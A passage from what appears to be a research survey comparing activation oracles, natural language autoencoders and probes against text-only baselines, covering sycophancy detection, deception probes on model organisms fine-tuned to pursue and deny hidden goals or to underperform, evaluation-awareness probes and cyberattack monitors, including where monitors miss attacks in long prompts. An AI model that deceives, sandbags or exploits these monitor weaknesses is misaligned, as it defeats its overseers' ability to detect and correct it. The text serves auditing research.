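The comparison isn't quite fair to the other explainers, because the model that graded the final answers had also supplied the rewards during training. More than a quarter of the improved inverters' outputs were highly repetitive. But if the question is about the text, an inverter and an ordinary model that reads its output can together do whatever an explainer does when it answers from one activation. The two-step tool also produces the recovered text, so an auditor can see whether a wrong answer came from a bad reconstruction or from the model that read it.

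### Activation oracles on tasks that nearby text does not solve

Inversion is an especially likely explanation for the successes of activation oracles, because they are trained so heavily on it. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) therefore looked for tasks where the words near the activation don't contain the answer. They used the oracles Karvonen and colleagues released for the Qwen3 models, mostly with the 32-billion-parameter version as the target. The oracle scored at or near chance on each of three such tasks.

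**Predicting a number.** The target had to answer an arithmetic problem without writing out any steps. The oracle received activations from either the whole problem or only the formatting tokens just before the reply, and had to name the number the target was about to produce. It kept giving answers like "the number 10" or "value of 12", whether the result was −8369 or 138, and even for 1 + 1. With activations from the whole problem, an oracle could in principle have recovered the problem and solved it, so in this condition it also failed at inversion. Jakkli and colleagues note that the right number might have ranked high among the oracle's less likely outputs, which they didn't check.

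Jakkli and colleagues tested the oracle on **detecting sycophancy**, which here means giving the answer the user seems to want. They collected moral dilemmas on which a hint about the user's preference reliably switched the target's answer from A to B. The target's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer, then defended B without mentioning the user. They measured how well the oracle separated these replies from ones without the hint using the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen sycophantic reply gets a higher score than a randomly chosen other one. Guessing gives 0.5. The oracle reached 0.60 with activations from the full reply, and 0.55 when it had to predict whether the answer would be A or B. A probe on the same activations reached 0.77, but they tested it on its own training examples, which inflates the score. The comparison also used only ten prompts with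 the hint and ten without, so the gap between oracle and probe is weak evidence.

**Noticing missing information.** The target received either a complete problem, such as one that gives a swimming pool's length and width, or an incomplete version that gives only the floor area. The researchers found 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", in the target's reasoning about the complete problems, then forced it to produce the same phrases while it worked on the incomplete versions. The oracle therefore received activations from identical tokens in both conditions. It reported missing information for 59% of the phrases from complete problems and 57% of those from incomplete ones. It gave the same verdict in 53 of the 54 pairs and never named what was missing.

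The conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, describes these as tasks where text inversion cannot help. Recovering the words next to the activations does not help, but attention also carries traces of earlier text forward. An oracle could therefore solve the last two tasks by inversion if it recovered the user's hint, or the incomplete problem, from a later activation. Passing them would not prove that an oracle had read anything beyond the prompt, although failing them is strong evidence that it relies on nearby words. To rule out inversion entirely, a test has to keep all the text the same and change the model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) does this with three fine-tuned copies of one model, and a verbalizer gives a different answer for each.

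Jakkli and colleagues got more mixed results on explaining why a model backtracks, which means interrupting its reasoning with a word like "Wait" and reconsidering. They selected 2,300 such points where the preceding text didn't make the reason obvious. About 10% of the oracle's explanations were correct and specific, and about 5% remained after the researchers removed those that a language model could also have given from the preceding text. In 15 cases, they then edited the earlier reasoning so that the target backtracked for a different reason, but kept the tokens given to the oracle the same. The oracle's explanation changed correctly in eight cases, each time repeating a keyword from just before those tokens.

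Some of the oracle's better results have the same weakness. Given four possible reasons for backtracking, it chose the right one 66% of the time, compared with 47% for a language model that saw only the tokens at that point. With only 15 questions, that is a difference of three answers. The oracle also scored much higher than the language model at naming the preceding tokens in a chain of thought (0.45 compared with 0.20), but this task is text inversion, and the language model could not see those tokens. This kind of baseline is too weak because the activations carry information from the whole context, while the language model sees only a few words of it.

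The oracle can also answer from its own knowledge. Jakkli and colleagues asked it whether a Qwen model was hiding information about subjects that the Chinese government censors, such as the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. It detected censorship in five of nine cases with the target's activations and in seven of nine without them. A normal copy of Qwen that read the transcript also detected it in five. The oracle started as a Qwen model and learned the same facts in training, and its further training seems to have made it more likely to discuss them. Nine cases are too few to rank the methods, but the result shows why the researchers recommend running every oracle without activations as a standard check.

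Vague answers made all of this harder to judge. Almost half of the 77 responses sampled were generic enough to fit most problems, such as a statement that the model was uncertain about its calculations. More specific responses were often wrong. When the target model was working out how many ice cubes remained in a frying pan, the oracle's answer was about the number of eggs laid by two hens. An auditor who counts vague statements as correct will overestimate the tool, but excluding them leaves few statements to accept.

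### Calibration and the number of activations

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) attributes much of the failure on sycophancy to poor calibration. The Qwen oracles tend to answer "No" whatever the question. Suppose an oracle gives "Yes" a probability of 30% for every sycophantic reply and 10% for every other reply. It will always answer "No", so its accuracy will be 50% if the two groups are equal in size. But its AUC will be 1, because its probabilities separate the groups perfectly. On the paper's own version of the sycophancy task, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 but an AUC of 0.83.

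This explains why an oracle's written answers can hide a useful signal, but it doesn't fully explain Jakkli and colleagues' result, because they also reported AUCs. A bias towards "No" lowers an AUC only if one calculates it from the written answers rather than the probabilities behind them. An AUC calculated from written answers equals the average of the accuracies on the two groups, so an oracle that always says "No" scores 0.5. The score of 0.83 also doesn't show where the signal came from, because the oracle may have recovered traces of the user's hint from the chain of thought.

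*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) provides further evidence that free-text answers understate what oracles can extract. The researchers tested four oracles on models fine-tuned to keep a word secret. When the oracle had to write the word, it succeeded in 17% to 65% of cases. When the researchers instead compared the probabilities it gave each word in a list of 20 candidates, accuracy rose for every oracle and more than doubled for one. In free text, generic words such as "secret" had taken probability away from the right answer. Asking the oracle to state its confidence as a number gave no useful signal. The list method requires some idea of the possible answers, which seriously limits its use in searching for unknown problems.

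For open questions, Bauer and colleagues recommend sampling ten answers and keeping an answer only if most of the samples agree on it. On a similar secret-word task, the oracle was right 46.6% of the time without this filter. Requiring at least eight of the ten samples to agree left only 19.4% of the cases, but the oracle was right in 94.3% of those.

They also found that oracles need more activations than earlier tests had supplied. They asked oracles why Qwen3-8B was about to backtrack and graded the explanations from 0 to 5. The original oracle averaged 1.26 with only the last token's activation and 2.10 with activations from the last 50 tokens. It matched Qwen3-8B given the full text without activations at about 20 tokens, and beat it at 50. Jakkli and colleagues had given their oracle activations from only the few tokens around each backtracking point, which may explain some of its poor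 performance.

However, a wider window also makes inversion easier, and an oracle with 50 activations can probably recover much of the recent reasoning. The comparison with Qwen3-8B, which had the actual text, makes it less likely that recovery alone explains the result. But Qwen3-8B was not trained for the task, and the explanations were still poor, at about two points out of five.

### Questions built to resist inversion

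Bauer and colleagues also changed what the oracle learns. They argue that the LatentQA questions used in the original training encourage inversion and guessing, since they ask for details of a complicated prompt that may be hard to retrieve from the activations. Their replacement starts from a chain of thought that the target itself wrote. A stronger language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then does the following:

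1. It splits the chain of thought into an earlier and a later part.
2. It writes a question about the later part, choosing one that is hard to answer from the text of the earlier part but plausibly answerable from its activations.
3. It takes the answer from the later part.

During training, the oracle receives activations from the earlier part only. If the target is about to notice an arithmetic mistake, for example, the question might ask what it will correct. Repeating the earlier words would do little to answer this, but information about what the target is preparing to do would help. The conference abstract of *Building Better Activation Oracles* calls the two requirements targetedness (inversion shouldn't solve the question) and solvability (the activations should contain enough information to solve it).

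Both requirements depend on Sonnet's judgement. It sees the text but not the activations, so it can only guess which answers the activations contain. If the target had not yet formed a plan at the split, a capable oracle could still do well by using recovered text and its own knowledge to predict how such reasoning usually continues. The design therefore makes simple repetition less useful but does not rule out inversion followed by inference. Bauer and colleagues recommend checking individual questions by giving them to a text-only reader.

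To measure the effect, they built AObench, a set of 11 tasks that includes versions of Jakkli and colleagues' tests. One task supplies activations of the same tokens from different contexts and checks whether the oracle's answers differ. On a scale adjusted for guessing, the new questions alone raised the overall score from 0.244 to 0.310. Separately, replacing web pages with the target's own writing in the text-prediction tasks raised it from 0.244 to 0.274. Combining these changes with activations from five neighbouring layers and a stronger injection of the activations raised the score to 0.435. The new oracle was less vague and invented fewer details, although Bauer and colleagues report that it still does so frequently.

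Even if an oracle scores better on AObench, an equally well-trained model that reads only the text might do the same. Early in their project, Bauer and colleagues trained a model on the same objective but gave it the full preceding text instead of activations, and it performed about as well as the oracle. They are too unsure of the result to treat it as strong evidence. The result is plausible, though, because the text reader and the target are the same underlying model, so the reader can compute much the same activations from the text and learn to use them. If the result held on all tasks, they write, oracles would still be useful for finding out what a particular activation contains and for auditing models that differ from the reader. Oracles would have no advantage for monitoring a model whose full text is available.

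### The strength of the reader

The results so far mostly compare an explainer with a reader of similar ability. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, show how much can change with a stronger one. They trained an NLA, the pair of models that turns activations into text and back, on the activations of Qwen3-8B. They then tested whether its descriptions reveal three things about the author of a text:

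- the age group of a blogger, from 901 posts
- the period in which a book was written, from 996 excerpts dated between 1700 and 1920
- the native language of someone writing in English, from 849 essays and nine possible languages

The researchers removed texts that stated or directly implied the answer. They then asked Qwen3-8B about each attribute with 32 wordings of the question, once giving it the original text and once giving it only the NLA's descriptions of activations from four to eight places in that text. For almost every wording, Qwen3-8B was more accurate with the descriptions. Since the same model read both, the gain can't come from a difference in reading ability.

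Bazzani and Mossing interpret this as latent knowledge, meaning information that a model has in its activations but can't or won't report when asked. A writer's native language affects which words come next, so representing it helps a model predict text. Qwen3-8B's training as an assistant probably included little practice in naming it. In terms of usable information, the essay contains evidence of the writer's native language that Qwen3-8B can't use when it answers an ordinary question, and the NLA puts that evidence into a form the model can use.

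The result has another possible explanation. The warm start taught this NLA to imitate notes that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote from the text alone. If some of those notes mention a non-native writer or an old-fashioned style, the NLA may have learned to infer such things from traces of the text. It would then be reporting its own inferences, which the target never represented. The reader also got eight sampled descriptions from each place, which gave the NLA many attempts at interpreting the text. However, scores on all the evaluations rose sharply during the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning, which rewards reconstruction. This suggests that the descriptions were picking up more of what the activations contained. A copy of Qwen3-8B trained to write Sonnet's notes directly from the text would be a useful control.

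Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, was far more accurate than Qwen3-8B when it read the text alone. So the input contained the information that had seemed to be available only through the activations, and Qwen3-8B had failed to extract it. An auditor with access to Opus 4.8 who wants to know the writer's native language has little reason to use an NLA trained on Qwen3-8B. As in the invented example of the hospital messages, how much a tool adds to the text depends on who reads the text.

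Opus 4.8 was much less accurate on bloggers' age than on the other two attributes, and neither longer training nor the researchers' improvements to the NLA raised the NLA's score on age much. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about age. If a blog post gives few clues to its author's age, the target can't compute the age from the post, and no explainer can recover it from the target's activations. With latent knowledge, by contrast, the input contains the evidence and the model has processed it but doesn't report the result.

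Opus 4.8 may correctly infer from an essay that its author grew up speaking Japanese, but this doesn't show whether Qwen3-8B represented that fact. If the audit concerns whether Qwen3-8B treats Japanese writers differently, the NLA's descriptions could be useful evidence even when they are less accurate about the author than Opus is. To show that they are useful, the NLA would have to predict what Qwen3-8B represents or does in cases where that differs from the truth about the author. A Japanese speaker's essay that Qwen3-8B attributes to a Korean speaker would be a better test than one it classifies correctly, because a strong model that sees only the text would name Japanese, while a faithful description of Qwen3-8B's activations would name Korean.

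The evaluation also has to change with the model under audit, because it requires attributes that the model represents but can't reliably report. Bazzani and Mossing found that Opus 4.8 can report the current attributes too well for this purpose. They expect these attributes to work for models about as capable as Qwen3-8B and recommend finding new ones for stronger models.

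## Probes compared with classifiers that see only the text

A probe can be highly accurate without relying on anything the target model has worked out about the task, even though, unlike an explainer, it has almost no knowledge of its own. It may have learned the task from its labelled examples and used the activations only to identify the words. Or the labels may coincide with surface cues in the prompt, such as its length, format or vocabulary, which any text classifier could use.

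### Control tasks and untrained networks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested their random-label check on probes that used ELMo's activations to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random label and used that label wherever the word occurred. If "walk" was assigned "adverb", every "walk" in the training and test sentences counted as an adverb, whatever its role. These labels follow no grammar, so a probe can get them right only by recognising a word and remembering its label. The table shows how selectivity, the accuracy on parts of speech minus the accuracy on the control task, varies with the type of probe.

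| Probe on ELMo's first contextual layer | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units was the most accurate by a small margin, but it learned the random labels almost as well as the real ones. Its accuracy is therefore weak evidence that ELMo represents grammar. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points and more than tripled the selectivity. The larger probe also tended to label "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, when the correct label is singular. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the probe detected signs of a plural and of a proper noun separately and combined them itself.

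Another control is to probe an untrained network, whose weights are random. If a probe succeeds there, the network's training can't be the reason. Hewitt and Liang used a partial version, which kept ELMo's trained word vectors but passed them through untrained layers. A linear probe for parts of speech reached 96.3% accuracy on this network, compared with 97.2% on ELMo's first contextual layer and 96.6% on its second. The second layer was only slightly more accurate than the untrained network, but its selectivity was much higher, at 31.4 compared with 20.6. Hewitt and Liang infer that probes on the second layer rely less on the word's identity and more on something ELMo learned.

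Selectivity depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on random labels dropped substantially when the activations came from a model with random weights. High selectivity can therefore mean that the probe is too simple to memorise words, or that words are hard to identify from the activations.

Researchers still use randomly initialised models as a control. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Before the Word*, includes one in a test of whether a description of an object produces activations that predict the object's name. But an untrained network has not learned to process language, so a probe that does better on the trained model shows only that training helped. A linear probe could be highly selective, do far better on the trained model than on an untrained one, and still detect "the user is a doctor" from traces of the word "hospital".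 To find out how much the probe relies on such traces, researchers need to compare it with a classifier that receives only the same text.

### Word counts and other simple baselines

The most common text classifier in this work is a linear classifier trained on TF-IDF features. TF-IDF represents a text by how often each word occurs, with more weight on rare words, and ignores word order. It can still perform well. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) reports a probe that sorts questions by the level of thinking they require with 90% accuracy, compared with 16.7% for guessing. TF-IDF reached 73% on the same questions, so word counts were enough for about three-quarters of the probe's advantage over guessing. A classifier that used sentence embeddings, vectors meant to capture a sentence's meaning, reached only 62%, so comparing the probe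 with that classifier alone would have led to an overestimate of what the activations added.

*Structured but Silent* (2026) makes the comparison harder by using queries with misleading wording. It tests probes that predict which capabilities a query requires. On 220 of these queries, probes on Llama 3.1 8B were right 79% of the time, while classifiers using word counts, word sequences or sentence embeddings were each right about 62% of the time. The probes evidently relied on more than word counts. But all three baselines extract less information from a query than Llama does, so the gap may only reflect that difference.

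*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) compared a probe with a text-only classifier to find out when a model makes a decision. The model, Qwen3-8B, follows a group conversation and must decide whether to speak or stay silent, usually after writing out its reasoning. Before the reasoning, the probe predicted the decision with an AUC of 0.664, compared with 0.631 for a TF-IDF classifier using the conversation text. The difference was smaller than the variation in either figure across data splits. The probe's AUC stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 through the first three-quarters of the reasoning, then rose to 0.976 at the end.

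Mendi and Bent had to remove a surface cue from their data to get these figures. The moments that called for speaking came from purpose-written scenarios, while many of the silent moments came from ordinary dialogue, so a probe could do well by telling the two sources apart. They therefore trained and tested probes within one type of scenario at a time. On complete conversations, they did find a modest signal beyond the text baseline, and it was present before the reasoning.

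The rise to 0.976 is weaker evidence than it appears, because by the end the model has written down its reasons, which the TF-IDF classifier never received. A reader of the reasoning might predict the decision just as well. Mendi and Bent similarly warn that probes for the model's reasons may recover the explanation it has just written. They avoided this problem by fine-tuning a version of Qwen3-8B to decide immediately, without writing any reasoning. On that version, the probe reached 0.997 and the text baseline 0.621. But the activation comes from just before the model outputs its decision, so the probe may only detect the token about to appear.

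In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a more practical test on agents, models that work through a task in many steps. They trained probes to predict during the first six rounds whether an agent would fail, so that they could stop failing attempts early. They set the system to let 95% of successful attempts continue. With Qwen3-1.7B on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, the probes saved 41.6% of the tokens the agent would have generated, while a classifier that used only the agent's behaviour saved 9.9%. With Qwen-2.5-7B on a crafting game, the probes saved 42.2% and the classifier saved 24.8%. Adding the behavioural features to the probe brought no further gain.

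Those features were the probability of the agent's chosen tokens in the current and earlier rounds, the number of tokens it had generated, the length of the text so far, and the number of rounds with words like "error" in the feedback. None of them describes the task, so the baseline can't distinguish a two-step recipe from a ten-step one, whereas the activations can carry that difference from the first round. Ruan and colleagues tested their probes on tasks absent from the training data. This rules out memorisation of particular tasks, but the probes could still be detecting task difficulty. The researchers chose features that take little compute, to match the probes, and limit their conclusion to the features they tested. They did not include a language model that read the task and the transcript, which would be a much stronger baseline.

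### Probes for correctness

Many researchers have trained probes to predict whether a model's answer is right, and some conclude that models contain information that their answers don't express. The main alternative explanation is that the probes pick up how difficult the question is. Models fail more often on hard questions, and the text of a question often shows how hard it is.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, first made this comparison in the usual setting, where a model writes its own answer. Qwen3 models wrote conclusions to logic problems, and two stronger language models graded them. Before the model answered, four measures of difficulty, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, predicted correctness better than any probe in transfer tests. After the answer, a classifier using ten features of the visible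 text, such as its length and completeness, reached an AUC of 0.947 for the 4-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.818 for the probe. The models mostly failed by writing fragments, so a classifier could recognise a wrong answer without assessing its logic.

In the next experiment, models judged conclusions instead of writing them, so the answer was a single word and its style could reveal nothing. Half of the 1,200 conclusions followed from the premises, and the other half differed from a valid one by a single edit. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered "YES" every time, but a probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964 on argument structures absent from the probe's training data. Word overlap between conclusion and premises gave an AUC of 0.759, and a general-purpose text encoder gave 0.642.

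An edited conclusion may sound implausible even to someone who hasn't seen the premises. Villuri and colleagues therefore ran the model on the conclusions alone and probed it again. They also built a maze task in which an ant makes several moves and the conclusion gives its final position. Every false position is the true endpoint of another ant's path, so the conclusion alone doesn't reveal whether it is true.

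| Test on Qwen3-0.6B | Probe AUC, full problem | Probe AUC, conclusion only |
|---|---|---|
| Logic, all edits | 0.962 | 0.817 |
| Logic, same words with roles swapped | 0.915 | 0.592 |
| Maze, 2–3 moves | 0.704 | 0.500 |
| Maze, 4–6 moves | 0.581 | 0.500 |

Much of the probe's success on the logic problems came from the conclusion. When the edit was a negation, the conclusion alone was enough for a score of 0.933. When the words match, however, the probe depends heavily on the premises, which suggests that the model had computed something about whether the conclusion follows from them.

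A strong model that reads only the text would also do well on this task, since the text determines whether a conclusion is valid. Qwen3-4B got 93% right when asked directly. That result is compatible with the claim that Qwen3-0.6B had worked out the answer internally. Supporting that claim requires ruling out that the probe did the logic itself, so the text-only baseline should be about as limited as the probe.

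The knowledge also showed in the model's output scores, even though it always answered "YES". Before a model picks a word, it gives each candidate a score, and the difference between the scores for "YES" and "NO" separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.887. The difference always favoured "YES", but usually by more when the conclusion was valid. Moving the threshold raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%, with no access to its activations. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the score difference had an AUC of 0.980 and the probe 0.989. An auditor who can see output probabilities would therefore gain little from the probe.

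Other recent tests find that question difficulty and visible text account for much of what correctness probes detect. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studies models that run the same layers several times. When the baseline left out difficulty, the activations appeared to contribute roughly three times as much. On a logic task, the probe could still distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question, which difficulty can't explain. But a text-only classifier fine-tuned to predict correctness did about as well as the probe across questions, and on one of the two datasets it also matched the probe among answers to the same question.

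Some evidence favors the probes. In *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026), a difficulty probe beat baselines based on the problem's length and on how predictable its wording was to the model. But the comparison on small models has only 34 cases, and the researchers had already used that data to choose the probe's direction. Length and predictability are also cruder measures of difficulty than a language model's judgement of the question.

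Even a probe that detects more than difficulty may not detect correctness. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) distinguishes answers that are right from answers that the model judges to be right. Where the two conflict, probes trained on correctness can score wrong answers that the model endorses above right answers that it rejects. This ranking is the opposite of what an auditor looking for errors would want, but it is more useful evidence about the model's beliefs than high accuracy, because a text-only classifier with access to the right answers would rank them the other way round. Some of the effect may still come from the text, if the model endorses wrong answers that look convincing to any reader.

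### Probes for deception

A careful reader can often detect a lie from the transcript alone, for example when a tool reports that a test failed and the assistant tells the user that it passed. *Caught in the Act* (2025) therefore compares deception probes with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which judge the same arguments from their text. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) looked for lies that no reader could detect from the transcript. They trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts, roughly half of which contain a falsehood that can be recognized from context or common knowledge, then tested them on cases where detecting a lie requires knowledge of the model.

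The best-controlled of these tests uses model organisms, which are models that researchers have fine-tuned to have a known flaw. Each organism pursues a hidden goal, such as steering customers towards a fictional cloud company, and denies it when asked. An organism that has a particular goal and one that doesn't can deny it in the same way, so a reader of the transcripts can only guess which is lying. In one such comparison, with the models' reasoning removed, the probe had an AUC of 0.995. It flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials.

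Hollinsworth and colleagues also compared each of eight organisms' denials of its own goal with its denials of goals it didn't have. The AUC was above 0.90 for five organisms, just over 0.80 for two, and 0.63 for the last, which was trained to underperform at mathematics. The researchers argue that this model may not have believed it had the goal, since the AUC rose to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the behaviour. That is plausible, but if any low score can be explained this way, it is hard for a probe to fail the test.

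In these comparisons, the lies and the honest denials concern different topics. Fine-tuning could have made an organism's activations unusual whenever its own topic came up, whether or not it was lying. The cloud-company organism offers a partial check because it has its goal only when the system prompt identifies the user as an enterprise customer. For those customers, the AUC was 0.997. When the prompt identified a free user, the same denial was true, and the probe flagged it only 2% of the time. The topic alone therefore doesn't trigger the probe, but the probe could still be responding to the customer type, which appears in the text.

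As with correctness, the model's output probabilities also contained this information. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each organism whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities of the two replies. The median AUC over the eight organisms was 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe, so the probe's advantage over the transcript did not extend to this follow-up question.

The other two tests match the text less closely. In one, a hint pushes the model away from an answer it gives consistently when asked normally. The transcript contains the question and the final answer, so a reader who knows the subject can often see that the answer is wrong and suspect a lie. The other covers Chinese models' answers to politically sensitive questions, where the AUC was at least 0.98 for all but the smallest model. Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled these answers by reading them, so a capable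 reader can tell the two classes apart from the text. Hollinsworth and colleagues include this test for auditors who have access only to models with the same censorship. The high scores are useful to those auditors but don't show that detecting the lies required the activations.

### Probes for evaluation awareness

If a model can tell that it is being tested, its good behaviour in the test may not carry over to ordinary use. To detect this, researchers have trained probes to separate test prompts from prompts typical of deployment. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) derives its probes' directions from the difference between the model's average activations on the two groups of prompts. It compares the probes with classifiers that use prompt length or special tokens, and with random directions. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large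 Language Models* (2025) applies probes trained on the same kind of contrast to models of different sizes.

These baselines don't account for the prompt's format. Tests often use multiple-choice questions or tidy word problems, while users write freely. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) therefore varied format and context separately. The standard probe was trained on 1,076 exam questions and 1,076 ordinary user messages of matched length. Devbunova then had a language model rewrite user messages as benchmark questions, and took conversational prompts from MuTual, a benchmark for reasoning about dialogue. A second probe was trained on all four groups, so that format no longer predicted the label. The table shows the share of prompts each probe classified as evaluation, based on activations from layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B.

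| Prompts | Intended label | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | Evaluation | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational prompts from MuTual | Evaluation | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User messages | Deployment | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User messages rewritten as exam questions | Deployment | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe followed the format in both new groups. Rewriting user messages in a formal academic tone, without the exam structure, had almost no effect, so the probe responds to the template rather than the style. Devbunova concludes only that this training method can't detect models' awareness of evaluations, not that they lack it.

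The second probe's apparent success leaves the same question open, because its test prompts came from the same four sources as its training prompts. The probe may have learned to recognise openings of MuTual dialogues, or the topics that users ask about, and a text classifier trained on the same four groups might do equally well. It's also doubtful that the opening line of a dialogue shows the model that it is being tested. The label records where the prompt came from, and the model may be unable to infer that.

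### Monitoring and claims about beliefs

A developer can use a probe to block requests for help with cyberattacks without knowing whether the model recognises them as attacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) compare the error and cost of probes with those of language models that read the same prompts. Their error measure gives the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic. The selected probe had an error of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.71% for the smaller Flash-Lite, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. When the probe referred only its uncertain cases to Flash, the two together had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the uncertainty in these estimates is large. A probe that is only as accurate as a text reader is still worth using because it is so much cheaper.

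When a probe is used as a monitor, its reliance on surface cues matters if those cues stop working in deployment. A simple linear probe that averages over all tokens missed 14% of short attack prompts, but 99% of attacks placed in very long prompts. Kramár and colleagues reduced such failures by changing how the probe combines tokens, without needing to establish what Gemini believed about the prompts.

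Supporting a claim about what a model believes requires comparing the probe with a classifier that sees only the text. If a user pastes a homework question with four answer options into a chat, Devbunova's standard probe will probably classify the conversation as an evaluation. An auditor who then reported that the model believed it was being tested would have evidence only that the prompt looked like an exam. To support the auditor's claim, the probe would have to distinguish cases that look the same to a text-only classifier, as a probe did for the two models that gave the same denial.

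## Tests with knowledge planted in the target model

A text-only reader usually knows the same facts as the target and the explainer, so comparing it with the explainer often can't show whose knowledge produced an answer. Researchers therefore plant knowledge in the target by fine-tuning it on invented or rearranged facts, which they keep out of the prompt and the explainer's training. For example, an experimenter could teach a copy of the target that people who write about hospital night shifts are pharmacists. A text-only reader of the hospital message would guess "doctor" or "nurse". If an explainer answers "pharmacist" for this copy and "doctor" for the original model, the difference can only have come from the activations.

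The test assumes that the target has learned the facts and retrieves them while processing the prompt, so that they are in the activations the explainer receives. If either assumption fails, even a perfect explainer would score zero. The explainer must also be unable to guess the answers, or a useless one could score well.

### PersonaQA

Li and colleagues built a dataset of this kind, PersonaQA, about 72 fictional people. Each has a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. Two commercial language models wrote 500 biographies and interviews about each person, and the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the resulting roughly 36,000 texts. They then prompted this target model with "My name is" followed by one of the names, and asked the explainer about that person's attributes.

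The dataset has three versions, each used to train a separate target. In the original version, the attributes fit the name. The shuffled version keeps the names but randomly reassigns the attributes to other people. In the fantasy version, the names and attributes are all invented. The table shows the share of correct answers from LIT (the explainer trained on questions and answers) and from a model that saw only the text.

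| Version | What the target learned, for example | LIT, country | Text only, country | LIT, average of six attributes | Text only, average of six attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Mohammad Aziz is from Pakistan and likes cricket | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Shuffled | Mohammad Aziz is from France and likes skiing | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Fantasy | Gravos Brixuna is from Veloria and likes Zephyrball | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

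On the original version, LIT named the right country twice as often as the text-only model, but the shuffled version shows that it wasn't reading the target's knowledge. When the target had learned that Mohammad Aziz was French, LIT almost never reported France. Li and colleagues then scored explainers on the shuffled target against the original attributes, which that target had never learned, and LIT got 94% of the countries right. It had evidently recovered the name from the activations and guessed the country from the name. Its lead over the text-only model probably came from its short answers, since only the first 20 tokens counted.

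The results for Ministral, the other model tested, are stronger evidence that a text-only baseline is not enough on its own. On the original version, LIT named every country correctly, while the text-only model named only 3%, mostly because it refused or chatted until it ran out of tokens. A researcher with only this comparison would have attributed nearly all of LIT's score to the activations. But with shuffled attributes, LIT's score fell to 1%.

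The researchers also confirmed that text inversion can't pass the harder versions. An ordinary model that answered from the rebuilt prompt named 36% of the countries in the original version, the same share as the text-only model. It named 2% in the shuffled version and none in the fantasy version.

On the fantasy version, both LIT and Patchscopes scored zero on every attribute, although the target had learned much of the material. When completing sentences such as "Gravos Brixuna is from", the target got 86% of the answer tokens right for countries and 50% for board games, while an unmodified Llama got none. But an explainer can pass this test only by producing words it has never encountered, such as "Zephyrball", and would score zero even if it correctly described an unfamiliar ball game. The shuffled version is fairer because its answers are real countries and sports, so LIT's failure there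 is more informative.

### An explainer that knows more than its target

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned the explainer on invented people, to give it the missing vocabulary. They created 200 new people, with at most ten possible answers per attribute. They trained the target on all 200 and the explainer on 160, then tested the explainer on the other 40. They also trained a linear probe on the target's layer 15 activations at the last token, using the same 160 people.

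They then reversed the test. The explainer kept its knowledge of the invented people, but the activations came from an unmodified Llama that had never learned about them. An explainer that faithfully described these activations would score zero.

| Attribute | Target, asked directly | Probe | LIT, target knows the facts | LIT, target doesn't know them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
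| Food | 0.91 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Drink | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Music genre | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Sport | 0.97 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| Board game | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Average | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.27 |

LIT did slightly better with a target that knew nothing about these people. Nothing in the activations supported LIT's correct answers in the last column, so they were confabulations that were true only because the explainer remembered the facts or guessed well. Patchscopes showed the same pattern, averaging 0.35 for the target that knew the facts and 0.37 for the one that didn't.

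The natural way to measure what the target's knowledge contributes is to subtract one score from the other:

contribution of the target = accuracy with a target that learned the facts − accuracy with one that did not

For LIT this gives 0.24 − 0.27 = −0.03. The comparison isn't quite fair because the explainer had learned about the people in the reverse test but not about the 40 in the main test. A fairer test would use the same people, all unfamiliar to the explainer, with both targets.

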